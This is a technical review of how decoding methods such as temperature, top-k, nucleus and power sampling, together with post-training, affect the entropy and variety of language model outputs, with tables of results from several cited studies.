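*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the difference between temperature sampling and sharpening whole texts. Temperature sampling rescales probabilities at every token, using a divisor that depends on the text so far. After X, the two possible endings have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, whose squares add up to 0.68. After Y, both endings have a probability of 0.5, and the squares add up to 0.50. Dividing by the larger number after X cancels the advantage X gets from having a more predictable ending.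 Sharpening whole texts keeps that advantage because it divides the squared probabilities of all four texts by the same total.

More generally, *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that sharpening whole texts favors tokens that lead to more predictable continuations. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) proves that this sharpening is equivalent to low-temperature sampling with a correction for what may follow each token. The two methods agree at the last token because nothing follows it.

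The difference can matter for short answers too. Suppose a model asked to name a city answers Paris 20% of the time, and San Diego, San Jose and San Antonio 10% each, so Paris is twice as likely as San Diego. If "San" is a token of its own, its probability is 0.30. Setting T = 0.5 squares the probabilities, which gives "San" a weight of 0.09 and "Paris" a weight of 0.04. San Diego gets a third of the 0.09, or 0.03, so Paris is now only 1.3 times as likely. Applying the same temperature to whole answers would have made Paris four times as likely. The effect of temperature on the variety of answers therefore depends partly on which answers share their first token.

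Methods for sharpening the probabilities of whole texts have to approximate, because nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible texts. Karan and Du repeatedly rewrite part of a text and accept or reject the new version according to its probability. They report that this brought base models close to the reasoning scores of models trained with reinforcement learning, while answers to the same question stayed varied.

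But Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that such methods fail to sample accurately from the sharpened distribution with realistic amounts of computing. One method kept 64 partial texts in parallel, and within 64 tokens about 8 of them carried nearly all the weight. By the end, the texts descended from only six distinct beginnings. The method's failure, rather than the sharpened distribution, caused the low variety in that output. Talwar and colleagues also fine-tuned models to match the sharpened distribution more closely, which improved accuracy over an ordinary low temperature only for some models and tasks.

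### What decoders did to GPT-2's text

Holtzman and colleagues compared decoders on one base model, the 762-million-parameter version of GPT-2, released in 2019. With each decoder they generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens, most of them continuing the opening of a web page, and compared these with human text.

The table gives three of their measures. Perplexity is the effective number of next tokens the model was choosing between, calculated from the probability it assigns to the text, so a low value means predictable text. Self-BLEU measures how many short word sequences a passage shares with the other passages, so a high value means less variety. The last column gives the share of passages that ended in a loop, repeating a phrase at least three times.

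| Source of the text | Perplexity | Self-BLEU | Ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.4 | 0.31 | 0.3% |
| Ancestral sampling | 22.7 | 0.28 | 0.2% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 13.1 | 0.32 | 0.4% |
| T = 0.9 | 10.3 | 0.35 | 0.7% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.9 | 0.39 | 0.8% |
| Top-k, k = 40, with T = 0.7 | 3.5 | 0.44 | 8.9% |
| Beam search, 16 texts | 1.5 | 0.44 | 28.9% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.5 | 0.50 | 73.7% |

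By self-BLEU, GPT-2's own distribution was slightly more varied than human text, so the model gap was negative and greedy decoding caused all the loss of variety in its output. Nucleus sampling was close to human text on all three measures because it removed about as much variety as the model had in excess, though it didn't necessarily remove the right words.

Ancestral samples had a much higher perplexity than human text. An occasional odd token makes the tokens after it harder to predict, and such errors can build up in long samples.

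Repetition loops show that decoding can reduce variety within a text as well as between texts. Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase made GPT-2 assign a higher probability to repeating it again. Ancestral sampling usually breaks out of such a loop by drawing a different token, but greedy decoding can't.

Self-BLEU compares passages that continue different web pages, so it understates how much variety greedy decoding removes. A decoder that returns only one text per prompt still produces different texts, because the prompts differ. Wu and Farnia's figures for OLMo have the same problem. For repeated answers to one prompt, the effective number of outputs under greedy decoding would have been 1.

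Decoding can also change what a text means. In *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous*, Aina and Linzen (2021) used 20 sentence openings such as "The employees understood the contract". The contract may be what the employees understood, or it may begin a new clause, as in "understood the contract would be changed". They generated 100 continuations per opening and used a parser to classify them. On a sample of 80 sentences, the parser agreed with a linguist 99% of the time.

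The smallest GPT-2 model continued with a new clause 27% of the time under ancestral sampling. The share fell to 24% with p = 0.9, 22% with p = 0.6, and 23% with T = 0.6. For an LSTM, an older type of network, it fell from 19% to 15% with p = 0.6 and 14% with T = 0.6. The less common reading became rarer under every setting, so a researcher who used a low temperature to measure the model's preference between readings would have overstated it.

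The shifts are fairly small and come from only 20 openings. If a single choice between two tokens had determined the reading, a temperature of 0.6 would have cut 27% to 16%. One likely reason for the smaller drop is that many different words can introduce each reading, so lowering the temperature mostly moves probability among words that introduce the same reading. The 27% is also an average over openings, and a lower temperature would tend to make the new-clause reading more common where the model already preferred it.

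### Why practitioners truncate anyway

People tend to prefer the truncated text. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues had 146 crowdworkers rate nearly 10,000 GPT-2 continuations produced with 20 combinations of decoder and setting. Ancestral sampling gave the highest entropy and the lowest quality. At equally high entropy, temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling were rated about equally well. At low entropy, nucleus sampling was rated highest, followed by top-k and then temperature.

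In a separate test with 100 sentences, however, quality ratings rose with sentence probability up to a point and then fell, because the most probable sentences were often repetitive.

Holtzman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a score called HUSE, which uses both the model's probabilities and human ratings to measure how hard it is to tell generated text from human text. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 scored 0.97, and ancestral sampling scored 0.67. But they had to mix 10% of the original distribution back into the truncated one. Without this mixing, truncated text scored close to zero even though people liked it, because the truncated distribution gives nearly all human texts a probability of zero.

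The usual explanation for the poor quality of ancestral samples is that training leaves some probability on words that don't fit, as in Hewitt and colleagues' smoothing account. The total probability in this tail is not obviously wrong, however. Garcés Arias and colleagues found that the tokens dropped by nucleus sampling at p = 0.95 held about 4% of the model's probability and made up 4.7% of the tokens people had written. But the model may spread that 4% over thousands of words, most of which don't fit, where a writer would use one rare word that does.

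Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) prove in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that a probability cutoff can remove every token that never occurs in a given context. Suppose a model gives every token at least 95% of its true probability. Tokens that never occur can then receive at most 5% of the model's probability in total, so a decoder that keeps only tokens with more than 5% will never pick one of them.

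A cutoff that provides the guarantee can also reject valid answers. If a model spread its answer evenly over hundreds of cities, a 5% cutoff would reject all of them. Finlayson and colleagues also developed a method that uses the structure of the network's last layer to identify some improbable tokens as genuine. It can keep these tokens while dropping more probable but less suitable ones. In small tests, it did better than ordinary cutoffs at near-greedy settings.

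For many uses, the lost variety doesn't matter. In Eikema and Aziz's experiment, a single random translation of a new test sentence averaged 22.4 on METEOR, an automatic comparison with a human translation, while beam search scored 28.6. Someone who needs one good translation doesn't mind that the system would give the same one again. Ratings of single texts also don't reveal the loss. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues' raters saw five continuations at a time, each from a different decoder setting, so they couldn't notice if one setting kept producing nearly the same text.

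## Does a base model match human variety when nothing is cut off?

Base models do not match human variety under ancestral sampling. Their text is less predictable, token by token, than human text, and the difference grows as the text gets longer. But their continuations of a given opening seem to cover a narrower range of content than the training text does.

Two papers, one measuring entropy and the other variety, reached results that seem to require opposite changes in temperature. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, found too much entropy, which a temperature below 1 can correct. Wu and Farnia found too little variety and had to raise the temperature to about 1.9 to correct it.

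### Entropy that grows with the length of the text

Log loss is a model's average surprise per token on human text. Taking the same average over text the model generated by ancestral sampling gives the entropy of its generations. If the model's samples were statistically the same as human text, the two averages would be equal.

*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced this test. GPT-2's perplexity, the effective number of next words it was choosing between, was 23.7 on human text but 61.2 on its own long generations. Perplexity also rose for the three other models tested, with the smallest increase from 28.1 to 34.7.

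Cao and colleagues applied the test to 19 base models from four families (Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5), with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters. They call a model entropy calibrated if its calibration error is zero:

calibration error = average of −ln p(text) over the model's own texts − average of −ln p(text) over human texts

Since log loss can't be lower than the entropy of human text, a model with a positive calibration error has more entropy than human text, by at least the size of that error.

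Cao and colleagues gave each model 128 tokens from a Wikipedia article, a story posted on Reddit or a solution to a programming problem, and the model continued the text for up to 1,024 tokens. They used 5,000 examples of each kind. On human text, the log loss stayed level or fell slightly from the first tokens to the last. On the models' own text, entropy kept rising and ended well above the log loss.

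This is compatible with Zucchet and Linderman's finding that a trained model's entropy equals its loss, because that finding applies only to contexts taken from human text. In a long generated text, most of the context is the model's own output, where odd words build up.

A low loss doesn't rule out this rise in entropy. Braverman and colleagues proved that a model very close to the true distribution on each token can still have a very different entropy over long texts. As Cao and colleagues restate the bound, if a model has a forward KL of ε per token, its entropy at token t can be off by as much as ε + √(εt), ignoring constant factors. With ε at 0.01 nats, that is about 0.3 nats at the tenth token and 3.2 at the thousandth. This is a worst-case bound, so it doesn't imply that entropy will rise in practice.

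Entropy also varies widely between samples, so a base model with too much entropy on average still produces some text that is far too predictable. Cao and colleagues sorted excerpts generated by Qwen2.5-14B by their entropy. One at 0.07 nats per token was an encyclopedia entry about an episode of *The Office*, a kind of text they describe as copied from the training data. Excerpts at about 2.5 nats read like normal prose, and one at 7.6 was a jumble of symbols and code fragments.

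### Why larger models barely improve on prose

Cao and colleagues fitted a power law to the calibration error, in which the error is proportional to model size raised to an exponent. An exponent of 0 means size makes no difference. With an exponent of −0.3, a model ten times as large has half the error.

| Kind of text | Exponent predicted by theory | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
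| Wikipedia articles | 0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

For the newer families, these exponents imply that going from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters roughly halves the error on prose and cuts the error on code to about a sixth. For the older families, size made almost no difference on prose. Cao and colleagues speculate that the newer models do better because their developers finished pretraining on cleaner and less diverse text. If so, part of the improvement came from the data rather than from scale.

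The predictions in the table come from a simplified model of how generated text derails. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common token is proportional to 1/i^α, and a language model was trained on m tokens. It generates normal text until it produces a token that appeared only once in training. It has then derailed, and every later token comes from a higher-entropy distribution. If the chance of derailing is 1 in 10,000 per token, about 10% of texts have derailed by the thousandth token, so average entropy rises steadily with length.

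The chance of producing such a token is proportional to m^(1/α − 1). Cao and colleagues measured an α of 1.5 for code, which gives an exponent of −0.33, so ten times as much data cuts the chance by about half. For stories, α was 1.11, which gives an exponent of −0.10, so the same increase cuts the chance by only a fifth. At that rate, reducing the chance tenfold would take ten billion times as much data. More data repeats some tokens that had appeared only once, but it also adds new tokens that appear only once.

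The agreement with the measured exponents is suggestive, but it rests on three datasets, and Cao and colleagues say that more are needed. The formula strictly applies only when α is above 1, and α was 0.92 for Wikipedia, so the positive prediction in the table shouldn't be taken literally. Real networks can recover from an unfamiliar word, so applying the argument to them requires assuming that ideas in a text are distributed like words, with a long tail of ideas that appear only once in the training data.

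### What a lower temperature costs

Cao and colleagues also tried temperatures of 0.95, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. Each reduction lowered the entropy of the generations and raised the log loss on human text. The temperature that brought the calibration error to zero was similar for small and large models, which fits the finding that their errors are similar. This similarity may also explain why people truncate sampling from large models about as much as from small ones.

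The increase in log loss is expected, because training has already found the logit scale that gives the lowest loss on human text. Lowering the temperature corrects an error in the model's own text but distorts predictions that were well scaled for human text. Cao and colleagues measure diversity by log loss on human text, so when they write that a lower temperature reduces diversity, they mean that the model covers human text less well. They did not compare the content of the samples.

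Instruction tuning, which trains a base model on example requests and answers, also reduced entropy and raised log loss. In the Qwen2.5 family both effects were stronger in larger models, and the largest tuned models had too little entropy. For Llama 3, tuning seemed to increase the calibration error instead, which Cao and colleagues suspect was due to a misconfigured tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) gives that suspicion some support, because it reports that the tuned versions of both Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 wrote stories with much less variety of meaning than their base models did.

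In principle, a decoder could remove the excess entropy, bringing entropy into line with log loss, without making the loss worse. Braverman and colleagues proved that sharpening the distribution over whole texts can do this, unlike sharpening each token. Cao and colleagues proved that an approximation to that distribution is enough. For each candidate token, their decoder estimates how much entropy the rest of the text would have, and favors tokens that lead to more predictable text. The proof shows that the trade-off is avoidable, but the procedure is not a usable decoder because it needs a separately trained predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary.

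### Continuations that vary less than the training text

Wu and Farnia compared text continuations written by models with the actual continuations in the models' training data. They used three open models with about a billion parameters each, OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo, because researchers can obtain their training text. They took 20,000 short openings, or prefixes, from that text and had each model continue them.

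To measure variety, they used another network to convert every prefix and continuation into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They used the similarities between all pairs to calculate an entropy for the prefixes and continuations together, then subtracted the entropy of the prefixes alone. They report the result as an effective number of outputs.

| Model | Training text | Ancestral sampling | Nucleus sampling (p = 0.9) | Greedy decoding |
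|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 338.6 | 297.3 | 287.3 | 218.9 |
| Pythia | 262.6 | 241.8 | 232.2 | 176.4 |
| GPT-Neo | 260.0 | 238.5 | 229.6 | 179.4 |

For OLMo, the model gap of 41.3 makes up about a third of greedy decoding's shortfall of 119.7, and the decoder accounts for the other two thirds. Nucleus sampling's shortfall is only 51.3, so the model accounts for about four fifths of it.

In Pythia, the model accounts for 24% of the shortfall under greedy decoding and 68% under nucleus sampling. In GPT-Neo, the shares are 27% and 71%. Larger models did no better. In OLMo-3-7B, a newer model, the shares are 36% and 75%. Its score under ancestral sampling was 12% below that of the training text, the same gap as for the older OLMo.

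Wu and Farnia also ran a check that doesn't depend on embeddings. They counted the names of countries, sports and occupations in OLMo's continuations and calculated an effective number for each category.

| Source | Countries | Sports | Occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | 54.4 | 22.4 | 49.9 |
| Ancestral sampling | 41.9 | 18.4 | 44.7 |
| Nucleus sampling | 37.3 | 17.9 | 42.6 |
| Greedy decoding | 26.9 | 13.6 | 35.9 |

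Under greedy decoding, "UK" and "United States" together made up 40% of the country names, compared with 13% in the training text. Even under ancestral sampling, OLMo's country names were less varied than those in the training text, and the model accounted for 45% of the shortfall in variety under greedy decoding. This is perhaps the most convincing evidence in the paper, because the counts are easy to understand. But they pool all prefixes, so they measure the overall mix of names rather than the variety after any one prefix.

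### How much the split depends on the measurement

The one-third figure is much less certain than the paper's small error bars suggest, partly because of how Wu and Farnia drew the prefixes. They split the training documents into paragraphs and kept those with at least 500 characters and three sentence endings. In the main experiment, the prefix was the first three tokens of such a paragraph, and the continuation was the next two. They discarded everything before the paragraph.

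If a paragraph in the middle of a biography begins "She then moved", the writer's next words depend on the previous paragraph, which is not in the model's prompt. The missing text need not by itself create a gap between the model and the reference, because a model could in theory learn how such paragraphs continue on average across all biographies and stories. But the prompt doesn't show whether its three tokens open a long paragraph in the middle of a document or are the first words of a web page. Even a perfect model of the training documents could therefore produce a different mix of continuations from the reference, with more variety or less. Models also get little training on such short contexts, since most tokens in a document have far more text before them.

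The score is also hard to interpret. OLMo scores 218.9 under greedy decoding, even though each prefix has only one continuation, because the measure treats similar prefixes as partial repeats of one prompt. Suppose two prefixes have a similarity of 0.5 and their continuations have nothing in common. The entropy of the pairs is 0.69 nats and that of the prefixes is 0.56. The difference is 0.13 nats, or an effective number of 1.14, although neither prefix had more than one continuation. With 20,000 prefixes, this effect becomes very large. The scores also rise with the number of examples, so 338.6 is not a count of the ways people continue a text.

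The split also changes with the measure and the text length. The table shows OLMo's share of the shortfall in each case, calculated from Wu and Farnia's results.

| Measurement | Model's share of the greedy shortfall | Model's share of the nucleus shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 34% | 80% |
| Share of distinct word pairs, no embeddings | 35% | 78% |
| Embeddings from a different network (T5) | 47% | 86% |
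| A different formula for similarity (cosine) | 51% | 85% |
| An entropy that gives common outputs more weight | 50% | 86% |
| Prefix of 4 tokens, continuation of 4 | 4% | 38% |
| Prefix of 8 tokens, continuation of 64 | 47% | 83% |

The model's share of the greedy shortfall ranges from about a third to a half, depending on the embedding and the formula. Text length matters more. The gap almost disappears with four tokens of prefix and four of continuation, where ancestral sampling scores 529.5 and the training text 532.2. It returns at 64 tokens, but for these longer texts Wu and Farnia embedded each pair of tokens separately and joined the results, so either the length or the change in representation could explain its return. Such a representation also captures little of what a whole passage is about.

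The gap is smaller with longer prefixes. With an 8-token prefix, ancestral sampling scores 5% to 11% below the training text, depending on the model and the length of the continuation. With a 32-token prefix, it scores 2% to 5% below. But the measure hardly detects the kind of variety at issue when prefixes are long. For OLMo with a 32-token prefix and a 16-token continuation, even greedy decoding scores only 3% below the training text. The smaller gap is therefore weak evidence that base models match human variety when they have enough context.

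The direction of the difference was consistent. The training text had the highest embedding score in every comparison Wu and Farnia made between a model and its data, whatever the length, embedding or decoder.

### Too much nonsense and too little rare text

Text length could explain part of the disagreement. Cao and colleagues found almost no excess entropy in the first few tokens, and Wu and Farnia's main experiment ended after two tokens. But the shortfall in variety remained at 64 tokens, by which point entropy should have begun to rise, so length is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

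A better explanation is that the two papers measured different things. Entropy per token counts stray symbols as variety, so a model's entropy can be too high even when it uses too few unusual but apt words.

Suppose that after some opening, people use 8 common continuations 10% of the time each and 20 rare ones 1% of the time each. A model gives the common ones 11% each and the rare ones 0.45% each. It spreads the remaining 3% over 30,000 absurd tokens, at one in a million each.

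| | Entropy (bits) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Human continuations | 3.99 | 15.8 |
| Model, all continuations | 4.10 | 17.2 |
| Model, sensible continuations only | 3.57 | 11.9 |

The model is slightly more varied than people when measured by entropy, but its sensible continuations are a quarter less varied. Its log loss on the human continuations is 4.11 bits, almost equal to its entropy, as should be true on average for a fully trained model according to Zucchet and Linderman's result. Over a long text, the 3% of absurd tokens would raise the entropy further, as in Cao and colleagues' experiments. A measure based on similarity of meaning would probably give these tokens less weight, because it counts each one as new only to the extent that its embedding differs from the others.

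The true probabilities are known in this example, which is never the case for human language. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, therefore made an artificial language. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output, sampled at a temperature of 0.85, as the language to be learned. They then trained new models on a million sentences of this output and, for 500,000 unseen sentences, compared the new models' probabilities with the true ones.

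The new models gave most of the unseen sentences too little probability, and the error was larger for rarer sentences. Some underestimation was inevitable, since the average error in log probability on such a sample is the negative of the forward KL divergence, which is below zero for any imperfect model. The larger error for rare sentences is more informative, though sentence length may explain part of this, because rare sentences tend to be long and small errors at each token add up. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the underestimation, but the improvement leveled off before eliminating it.

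LeBrun and colleagues looked for the missing probability by applying up to 30 random edits, one after another, to the unseen sentences. The edits swapped, deleted, inserted or replaced tokens. The model trained on 30 million sentences gave the heavily edited versions too much probability. It could therefore underestimate the probability of a well-formed sentence and overestimate that of a garbled one, even when both were equally rare in the artificial language.

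This supports the explanation, with one difference. In the invented example, the common continuations gain a little probability, but LeBrun and colleagues did not find that their models overrated the most probable sentences. OLMo's narrower mix of country names suggests that real base models may also favor common answers, but no experiment described here has tested this against known probabilities. The artificial language came from a network of the same type as some of the learners, which should have made it easier to learn than English. LeBrun and colleagues acknowledge that it probably also had less structure than natural language.

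The results of other comparisons with human text also depend on what is measured. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) describes earlier research in which human news articles were more diverse than those of base models. It also describes a study in which human texts had more varied grammar than the models' texts but a less varied vocabulary. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) argues that base models do capture the diversity of human speakers, and reports that their continuations vary more than those of tuned models on three measures. That comparison with tuned models doesn't show that base models vary as much as people do.

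If base models give rare continuations too little probability and absurd tokens too much, no temperature can correct both faults. In the invented example, lowering the temperature to 0.8 cuts absurd tokens from 3% to 0.2% of the output, but also halves the probability of each rare continuation, from 0.45% to 0.22%. Raising it to 1.2 increases the probability of each rare continuation to 0.62%, still well below the human 1%, and increases absurd tokens to 17%.

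Wu and Farnia found this problem with OLMo. At a temperature of about 1.9, its continuations matched the training text's variety score, but by an automatic estimate, 7% of them fell outside the range of continuations in the training text. The continuations were also harder for a separate language model to predict, with an average loss of 4.94 against 4.68 for the training text.

Wu and Farnia prefer their own method, which generates ten continuations per prefix and gives more weight to the underrepresented ones. Only 2% of the reweighted output fell outside the range, but its average loss was 3.71, much further from the training text's 4.68 than the high-temperature output's loss was. They count a lower loss as better, which makes sense for quality, but the reweighted output was too predictable to match human text.

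## Why do chat models stay narrow whatever the decoder?

Chat models stay narrow because post-training changes the weights so that a few answers get most of the probability. A decoder can flatten the resulting distribution, but this usually adds nonsense faster than it adds good answers. The amount of variety that post-training removes is harder to determine, because many researchers measured it with decoder settings that also remove some variety.

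### What remains after each training stage

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the open model OLMo 3 (7 billion parameters) through its post-training, comparing 13 versions on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. They generated 16 answers to every prompt with each version, then used embeddings to measure the average difference in meaning between pairs of answers to the same prompt, so differences between prompts could not count as variety.

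OLMo 3 includes three lines of models trained from the same base model. The Think models write out their reasoning before answering, and the Instruct models answer directly. Both went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, then direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, and finally reinforcement learning. The six RL-Zero models had only reinforcement learning. The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained after each stage, averaged over the tasks.

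| Models | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | | | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's drop in variety came during SFT, which removed 62% of the base model's variety. The SFT examples were 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Cross-entropy training teaches a model to reproduce the variety in its data, so examples from two similar sources should produce a narrow model.

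Instruct started from the SFT version of Think. A second round of SFT, on answers from more sources, raised variety from 38% to 62% of the base model's level. This suggests that the examples matter more than the method. But the two sets of examples also differed in other ways, such as whether they included reasoning, so it's unclear which difference mattered. DPO then removed most of the variety Instruct had regained, and Instruct and Think ended up at about the same level.

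The RL-Zero models may have kept 93% of the base model's variety partly because training changed them less. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they solved 50% to 61% on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

Post-training reduced variety in meaning much more than variety in wording. For stories, the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 for the base model to 0.20 for Think, but a score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Judged by wording alone, the stories would seem more varied after post-training. The base model's low wording score may partly reflect repetitive text, which low temperatures encourage.

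Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning itself narrows Think's answers. They made the model skip its reasoning and report that variety did not recover. Their results support this for most tasks, but not for summaries. When Think summarized Reddit posts without reasoning, its variety score doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries were also worse, and GPT-4.1 mini, acting as judge, chose them over a reference summary 13% of the time, compared with 38% for summaries written after reasoning. Some of the recovered variety may therefore have come from summaries that contained different mistakes.

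### How much of the lost variety was wrong answers

A model that stops making mistakes usually gives less varied answers, because there are many ways to be wrong. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety again among correct answers only, on six tasks where a program can check the answers. The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model. The last column, calculated from their scores, shows how much of the total drop in variety remains when only correct answers count.

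| Task | All answers: base → Instruct | Correct answers: base → Instruct | Share of the drop that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following format instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Algebra (MATH) | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
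| Short programs (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

On HumanEval, nearly all of the lost variety was wrong answers, which aren't worth keeping. On the mathematics tasks, wrong answers made up about a third of it. In their text, Karouzos and colleagues give slightly lower shares for most tasks. They also give 38% for MBPP, but their own scores work out to 62% for Instruct and 65% for Think.

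These shares are rough because the measurement requires a model to give at least two correct answers to a prompt. The base model often gave fewer, so its scores come from a smaller and probably easier set of prompts. For stories and contested questions, no program can separate good variety from bad.

Losing correct alternatives makes it less useful to sample many answers and take the most frequent one, a common way to improve accuracy. Voting over 16 samples raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24 percentage points but Think's by only 0.4. Think had little room to improve there, but a comparison on algebra shows that variety matters too. Think without reasoning and an RL-Zero model both got about 49% right on the first try. Voting added 7 points for Think and 15 for the RL-Zero model, whose correct answers were about twice as varied.

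### A low temperature can exaggerate the difference

Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at T = 0.6 with top-p 0.95. Using the same settings is fair in one sense, but it narrows the base model's output as well as the chat models', perhaps in different proportions.

Suppose a base model splits its probability 60/40 between two answers, and a chat model splits it 90/10.

| | Base model (60/40) | Chat model (90/10) | Chat model's share of the base model's entropy |
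|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestral sampling | 0.97 bits | 0.47 bits | 48% |
| T = 0.6 | 0.92 bits | 0.17 bits | 18% |
| T = 0.6, then top-p 0.95 | 0.92 bits | 0 bits | 0% |

At T = 0.6, the probability of the chat model's most likely answer rises from 90% to 97.5%, so nucleus sampling drops the other answer. The chat model then seems to have no variety, although its learned distribution has about half as much as the base model's. In this example, the decoder removed more of the chat model's variety than of the base model's because post-training had made the chat model's distribution more uneven.

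In a partial check reported in an appendix, Karouzos and colleagues sampled the base model again at T = 1 with top-p 0.7. Its average variety score was 0.368, compared with 0.323 at the shared settings. They conclude that a difference of 11% is too small to explain the 62% loss during Think's SFT. But a top-p of 0.7 removes a lot of the distribution, so this did not test the base model's full variety. They also did not sample the chat models again. If Think's variety stayed the same at T = 1, Think would have kept about a third of the base model's variety instead of 38%. If Think's variety rose proportionally more than the base model's, as in the example, the true share would be higher than 38%.

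### Fewer plausible next tokens

*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) compared base and chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 using a less restrictive decoder (T = 1, top-p 0.9). The branching factor, which is the effective number of next tokens averaged over a text, was usually two to five times lower for the chat models. The difference could be larger at the start of an answer, such as 12 tokens for a base model and 1.2 for its chat version.

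Truncation probably exaggerates this difference too. If a chat model gives one token a probability of 90%, nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 drops all the others, and the branching factor at that position is 1. Also, even with a low branching factor of 1.2 choices per token, a model has effectively about 80 million possible 100-token texts. Most of these may be different wordings of the same answer, which would fit the finding that OLMo 3 lost variety in meaning but not in wording.

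If a chat model has few plausible next tokens, decoder settings should affect it less. Yang and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, with models that reasoned before answering. They measured the relative drop in accuracy when they replaced a temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.9 with ancestral sampling.

| Model | Type | Accuracy before → after | Relative drop |
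|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base | 54.0% → 37.0% | 31% |
| Llama 3 70B | Base | 78.0% → 63.5% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Chat | 63.0% → 50.5% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Chat | 66.3% → 59.7% | 10% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | Chat | 78.5% → 75.9% | 3% |

Yang and colleagues summarize the loss in accuracy as up to 31% for base models and usually under 10% for chat models, though one of the three chat models lost 20%. Chat models were less sensitive than base models of the same size. But these figures don't measure variety. A model's explanations can vary more without changing its accuracy, and a few stray tokens can lower its accuracy by spoiling its reasoning.

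Yang and colleagues also found that the branching factor tends to fall as a text gets longer, in base models as well as chat models, whereas Cao and colleagues found that the entropy of base models rises with length under ancestral sampling. Truncation probably explains the difference, because it removes many of the odd tokens that lead a long text astray.

Yang and colleagues investigated why the first words of an answer are so important by having the base version of Llama 3 70B write most of a text. Wherever its most likely next token had a low probability, the much smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct supplied a word instead. Most of these substitutions came early, and the base model's branching factor soon dropped. The base model had evidently already learned that text with a typical assistant's opening continues predictably. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest that post-training mostly steers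 a model toward such openings. The experiment shows that a few words can produce much of the narrowing, but post-training may also change the probabilities later in a text.

The training stage that narrows output most differs between models. For stories, SFT lowered the branching factor of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 by 42% and DPO by 21%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, SFT lowered it by 15% and DPO by 26%.

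### Base and chat models with nothing cut off

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions, each at 8 and 70 billion parameters. In one test, they asked each version for a random integer from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 usable replies. The base models spread their replies fairly evenly, with 7 slightly ahead. All the post-trained versions gave 7 much more often, and Meta's own version gave it most of the time. Post-training therefore seems to have strengthened a preference the base model already had. Every 70-billion-parameter version was further from an even spread than its 8-billion counterpart.

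When West and Potts asked for ten numbers at once, the numbers were spread more evenly, partly because the post-trained models avoided repeating themselves. Their most common result was a sequence with no repeats, which ten truly random draws from eleven numbers would give only about once in 650 tries. The base models most often gave three repeats, as a true random generator does. A model can therefore produce the right overall mix of numbers without choosing them randomly.

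West and Potts also sampled the models at T = 1 without truncation in games that reward unpredictability. In one game, the model hid in one of seven places, and the opponent read the model's probabilities directly and searched the most likely place. A player choosing uniformly at random would win 86% of the rounds. The 70-billion-parameter base model won 76%, and its post-trained versions won between 31% and 53%. Since the opponent used the model's own probabilities, the post-trained models lost more often because their learned distributions were more uneven.

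But each version received its instructions in its own format, so the difference could come from the chat format as well as from the weights. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested these separately in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They asked models for one draw from a distribution stated in the prompt, such as 70% A and 30% B, and repeated each request 200 times at T = 1 with no tokens excluded from sampling. They measured error as total variation distance, the share of replies that would have to change to match the stated distribution.

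| Model family | Average error, base model | Average error, chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

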